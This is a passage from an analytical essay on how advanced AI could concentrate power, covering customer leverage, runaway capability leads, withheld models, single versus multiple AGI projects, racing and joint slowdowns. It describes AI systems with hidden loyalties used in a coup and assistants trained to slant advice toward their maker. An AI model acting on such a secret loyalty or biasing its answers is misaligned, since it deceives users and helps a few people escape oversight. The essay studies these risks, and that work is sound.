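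Losing customers would not stop a coup once the AI systems were in place, because the coup could be over in hours and the people behind it would not need revenue in that time. Customers might have some influence earlier, when a company decides whether to supply an army and on what terms, but in the Pentagon dispute the government found another supplier.

The army's choice of supplier matters more than customers' choices. If it buys from several developers, its systems are less likely to all share one secret loyalty. Hadshar also supports training AI systems to follow the law, so that they would refuse an illegal order as a soldier might. This would replace some of the protection that human staff provide today, as long as the person giving the orders couldn't retrain the systems.

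### Outgrowing the rest of the economy

A company or country might instead become richer than everyone else combined. No company is close to this today. Hadshar notes that Walmart, the largest company by revenue, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world output.

If one economy grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, the faster one would need about 20 years to go from half of world output to 99%, or almost 40 years if it started from 1%. An economy that doubled every year could go from half to 99% in about seven. Hadshar thinks the faster-growing economy would also have to give up some of the benefits of trade, keep its technology from spreading, and accept the risk that one of its own factions would later outgrow the rest of it in the same way.

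Of the routes to concentrated power, selling AI labour gives customers the most leverage, at least at first. The world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, and a developer whose AI could do that work might collect a large part of it. But the money would come from businesses that could buy elsewhere if a comparable AI existed.

If customers had no good alternative to the leader's AI, refusing to buy it would be very costly. For example, a manufacturer that boycotted the AI might make an item for $100, while competitors using the AI made it for $60 and sold it for $70. The manufacturer would lose $30 on every item it sold at that price, and would probably go bankrupt before its boycott had any effect on the AI company. A boycott by all manufacturers could work, but each would gain by breaking it.

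Consumers' influence also depends on their having an income. If automation drove wages very low, most people would lose the money that makes them worth competing for as customers. Governments could replace their wages with payments, but then people's influence as customers would depend on whoever set the payments.

Automation could also weaken people's influence over governments. A government now has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, because they work and pay taxes. Hadshar expects this reason to fade if AI companies supply most of the government's revenue. Citizens could still vote, but she warns that events might move too fast for elections to have much effect.

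### Advice that favours the adviser

People also have to know about an abuse before they can leave over it. Hadshar considers interference with people's understanding the least studied of her three routes. Governments and companies could hide what their systems do, use AI to lobby individual politicians, or move faster than outsiders could follow. As people rely more on AI for advice, its answers could also favour the company that made it. A developer might train this bias into its model deliberately, or by accident because nobody had checked how training affected the model's answers about the company.

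This could affect even the decision to switch providers. If the tenant asks her assistant whether a rival would handle her dispute better, a provider that charges $20 a month would lose $240 a year if the answer led her to leave. She can also ask the rival, which has the opposite interest. If the answers conflict, she at least knows to look further.

Asking a second provider works less well when both companies want the same thing. In the Apex scenario, people ask their assistants about the merger, and both companies' models produce persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest. Real AI developers compete for users, but they may share an interest in weaker regulation or cheaper electricity. Their assistants could all give the same slanted answer about these policies, and a user might take the agreement as a sign that the answer was true.

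Hadshar argues from incentives and doesn't measure how biased current assistants are. Researchers could test this by asking several assistants about the same conduct while changing which company had supposedly done it. An assistant would be biased if it rated the conduct more favorably when it was attributed to its own maker. To find biases that all developers share, researchers would need to compare the assistants' answers with those of people who had no stake in the industry.

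If such a bias exists, customers could switch providers in response only after hearing about it from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee. Better protection for whistleblowers might therefore help more than making it easier to switch. People may also be harder to persuade than these scenarios assume, as Hadshar acknowledges.

### How a short lead could grow

All three routes are easier for a developer that is far ahead of its rivals. So far, leads have been short and the top model has changed often, but Buterin explains why this might not last. Exponential growth in every AI would keep the ratios between them the same, but faster-than-exponential growth would turn a small lead into a larger one.

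If capability doubles every six months, a developer with a three-month lead is always 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival. Suppose instead that capability grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a future date at which the formula gives infinity. When the leader is x months from T, a rival three months behind is x + 3 months from it, so the leader is (x + 3)/x times as capable.

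| Time left until T | Leader's advantage with steady doubling | Leader's advantage with growth as 1/(T − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.4 | 4 |
| 1 week | 1.4 | 14 |

A year before T, an observer would have trouble telling the two patterns apart. Capability is taking six months to double in both, and the leader's advantage is smaller in the faster pattern. But in the faster pattern, the next doubling takes three months and the one after that takes six weeks. Close competition today is therefore compatible with either future. A doubling time that kept getting shorter would be a better warning sign.

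Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that makes the same chips 100 times as useful. Whoever found it could immediately use it to find the next improvements before anyone else. His doubts carry some weight because he sympathises with the world Srinivasan and Naam want, one with many centres of power. He thinks all past political experience supports that goal, but that very advanced AI could make such a world unstable.

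*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines how realistic the fastest kinds of growth are. Formulas such as 1/(T − t) treat improvement as continuous, but each AI system takes time (the paper's "generation time") to build the next. Capability can't approach infinity by a fixed date T unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

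The paper illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of improving them. The faster researchers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. In this model, infinitely many doublings happen within four years. In practice, training an AI system and manufacturing a chip always take some time, so the process would stop speeding up at some point. The last row of the table is therefore less plausible than the others.

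This does not help the rivals much, because a lead can grow very large without capability ever becoming infinite. If each generation takes three months and squares the capability of the one before, capability goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. A rival one generation behind trails by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16. The paper finds that, unless generation times shrink towards zero, all faster-than-exponential growth is like this and does not become infinite at any date.

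The phrase "four times as capable" is also unclear, since intelligence has no agreed unit. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. Total work is then computing power times this efficiency, so a rival can make up for lower efficiency with more chips.

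Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 28% of the computing power of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had a three-month lead over the other four, and efficiency grew as 1/(T − t), where t is the current time and T is the time at which the formula becomes infinite, the others together would have about twice as much AI labour as OpenAI a year before T. By two months before T, OpenAI would have roughly as much as all four combined, even if they shared everything.

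A coalition of rivals would therefore need to act early. A forum post, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, argues that a leader becomes unstoppable if it passes a self-sustaining level of power before others can recognise the threat and combine against it. By this account, Napoleon's France lost because its expansion slowed and its enemies had time to overcome their differences. A commenter adds that copies of one AI may coordinate better than AIs from competing companies, which would favour the leader over the coalition.

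The post recommends watching how fast AI companies' revenue grows, and says Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, which is a doubling about every two months. But revenue is the kind of power that customers can most easily take away, and many of the companies in OpenRouter's data moved spending from Anthropic to OpenAI within months. Rapid growth in the computing power a company owned, or in what it could do without selling anything, would be better evidence that customers were losing the ability to limit its power.

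### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

Developers use AI to build AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples including writing code for new systems, designing a faster way to multiply matrices, and running experiments to improve a model. It describes these as minor examples of partial automation.

Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also said that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure, and outsiders have few ways to check either figure.

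Even if the figures are accurate, the share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI does 80% of it instantly, the project takes 76% as long, so research is about 1.3 times as fast. Researchers still have to choose what to try, wait for experiments and train the next model. If AI took over those tasks too, the speedup could be much larger.

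Whether the process is self-reinforcing also depends on the returns to self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* draws on a model of these returns by the economist Charles Jones, which weighs increases in research labour against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The lead among released models changes often, which suggests that no developer has yet gained a growing advantage from automated research, unless it is holding better models back. But the lead could change about as often if every leading developer were speeding up together, since rivals that automate research at the same time can stay close for a while. It would be most useful to measure how long developers take to produce each new generation of models, how much better each generation is, and whether the leader is pulling further ahead in unreleased models. Most of this information is available only to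 the companies.

### Capabilities that users cannot buy

Customers can reward or punish a developer only for products they can buy. Hadshar points out that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. She expects access to become more limited if capabilities get more dangerous or competition weakens.

Anthropic restricted access in this way in 2026, when it offered Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. A bank that Anthropic had not selected could take its business elsewhere in protest, but it would find nothing equivalent if other developers also kept their strongest hacking tools for approved users.

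Competition normally pushes companies to sell their best products. That pressure weakens if a model becomes more valuable inside the company than outside it. Suppose a chip earns $3 an hour answering customers' questions, and would add $2 an hour to future profits if used to develop the company's next model. The company then sells the chip's time to customers. If better AI raises the value of the research to $5 an hour, the company does better by keeping the chip for itself. Customers who leave then free up chips that the company already wanted for research.

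A developer can follow this strategy only while it can pay its bills. Anthropic has large computing commitments, so for now it needs customers or investors. A developer with a rich parent company or a large government contract could hold models back for longer.

Hadshar accepts that some restrictions protect the public, but warns that careless ones could leave a few executives or officials with abilities nobody else has. She suggests giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, when a wide release would be unsafe. These bodies could check the developer even if its customers could not, as long as the developer didn't choose them.

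### Several developers or one

If customers can't restrain a developer directly, other developers might. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their most advanced AI work into one project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

Forethought thinks merging competing developers would concentrate power, partly because competitors have the expertise to spot each other's wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The Amazon report that led to Fable 5's suspension shows that one company's staff can find problems in another's product, and that such scrutiny can give a government an opportunity to intervene.

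Competition also gets better models to more people sooner, because each developer needs sales to keep up. Forethought expects this to help the rest of the world protect itself. This benefit depends on customers, but a rival can expose a secret loyalty even if no one changes provider.

Several developers are also likely to stay more independent of the government than a single national project would, because the president and other officials can work closely with only so many companies. A single project would probably work so closely with the government that the two would no longer be separate centres of power. In the Apex scenario, the council gains control because everyone who might have challenged it is already inside.

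A single project could reproduce some of these benefits by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, publishing what its AI can do, and accepting a ban on political lobbying. A company with rivals has to sell access to survive, but these safeguards would only be policies, and Forethought doubts that they would hold because a very powerful project could ignore them.

Having several developers does not by itself stop one of them from gaining a large lead. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader could also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. This rule would limit the ratio of the leader's effective computing power to its rivals', however quickly the leader's grew. Rivals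 could buy the equivalent of the leader's best model from a year earlier if that power rose tenfold in a year, or from a month earlier if it rose tenfold in a month.

Having several developers raises concerns about safety and theft, because each has a reason to hurry and must protect its models from spies. Merging them into a single project would leave fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would also make the models a more tempting target. It could also prompt China to speed up. In what it describes as a rough note, last updated in March 2025, Forethought calls the overall balance very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good. It thinks the quality of the rules matters more than the number of projects.

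### Racing and the freedom to pause

Users have a real choice when AI developers are closely matched, but this also makes it harder for a developer to slow down. A developer with a three-month lead can pause for three months before its nearest rival catches up, but one with a smaller lead might have only a week.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it promises to take as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, so stronger competition weakens the promise.

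One defense of the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful company takes its place. The company that paused would lose customers and influence, and the dangerous model would still exist. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses.

Forethought points out that competition can also improve safety. Developers may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or build safer products because customers want them. Customer demand can only have this effect if customers recognise safer products, which is hard when the danger is a hidden loyalty or a risk to other people. Some of Anthropic's users complained about Fable 5's safeguards, so part of the market may prefer fewer of them.

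A larger lead would give a careful developer more time. Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States and China, and notes that faster American progress could, counterintuitively, reduce the pressure to race by allowing a longer pause later. The benefit depends on whether the leader uses the time to be careful. The leader could instead use a large lead to gain control, and users would by then have no comparable rival to turn to.

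### Slowing down together

Developers could avoid the penalty for pausing alone by slowing down together. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists possible restrictions, including speed limits, compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. These restrictions would have quite different effects on the balance between a leader and its rivals.

Under a speed limit that allows capability to double every six months, a company with a three-month lead stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. A compulsory pause at a fixed level of capability would remove that lead if it lasted at least three months, because the leader would have to wait while its rival caught up. Users would then have two equally capable providers to choose between. A rule that only licensed companies may train advanced models could instead protect existing licence holders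 from newcomers. Forethought suggests a version of licensing in which a central body must approve the training of much more capable AI while several developers continue to compete.

Any joint slowdown deliberately stops customers from rewarding a developer for going faster, and a cartel that holds back a product has the same effect. A slowdown differs from a cartel if it limits only the training of more powerful models, because the developers still have to compete on price, privacy and the treatment of their customers. They gain joint control over the market if they also decide who may enter it or which customers to serve. Companies that wrote and enforced the rules themselves would have an obvious reason to extend them in this way.

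Buterin thinks people will accept limits on AI more readily if the limits are narrow. His example is nuclear weapons, where inspectors have intrusive powers but use them for one purpose. He also says the United Nations won wide acceptance partly because it was fairly weak. The boundary between what is dangerous and what is not is less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. He suggests exempting models that run on ordinary consumer hardware, which would let people keep an alternative that doesn't depend on the developers or the inspectors. The exemption would become more dangerous as those models improved.

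Dario Amodei rejects the idea that societies must choose between regulating AI, which some people fear will concentrate power, and distributing it widely (Fortune, 2026). A rule could do both by limiting the most dangerous training and requiring developers to share what is safe to share. But someone would have to inspect large data centres to find out who was breaking the rule. An inspector that answered to one government could pass on what it learned or treat that government's favoured company more gently. Inspectors from several governments would be harder to misuse, but they would need access to sites that their own countries' rivals consider military secrets.
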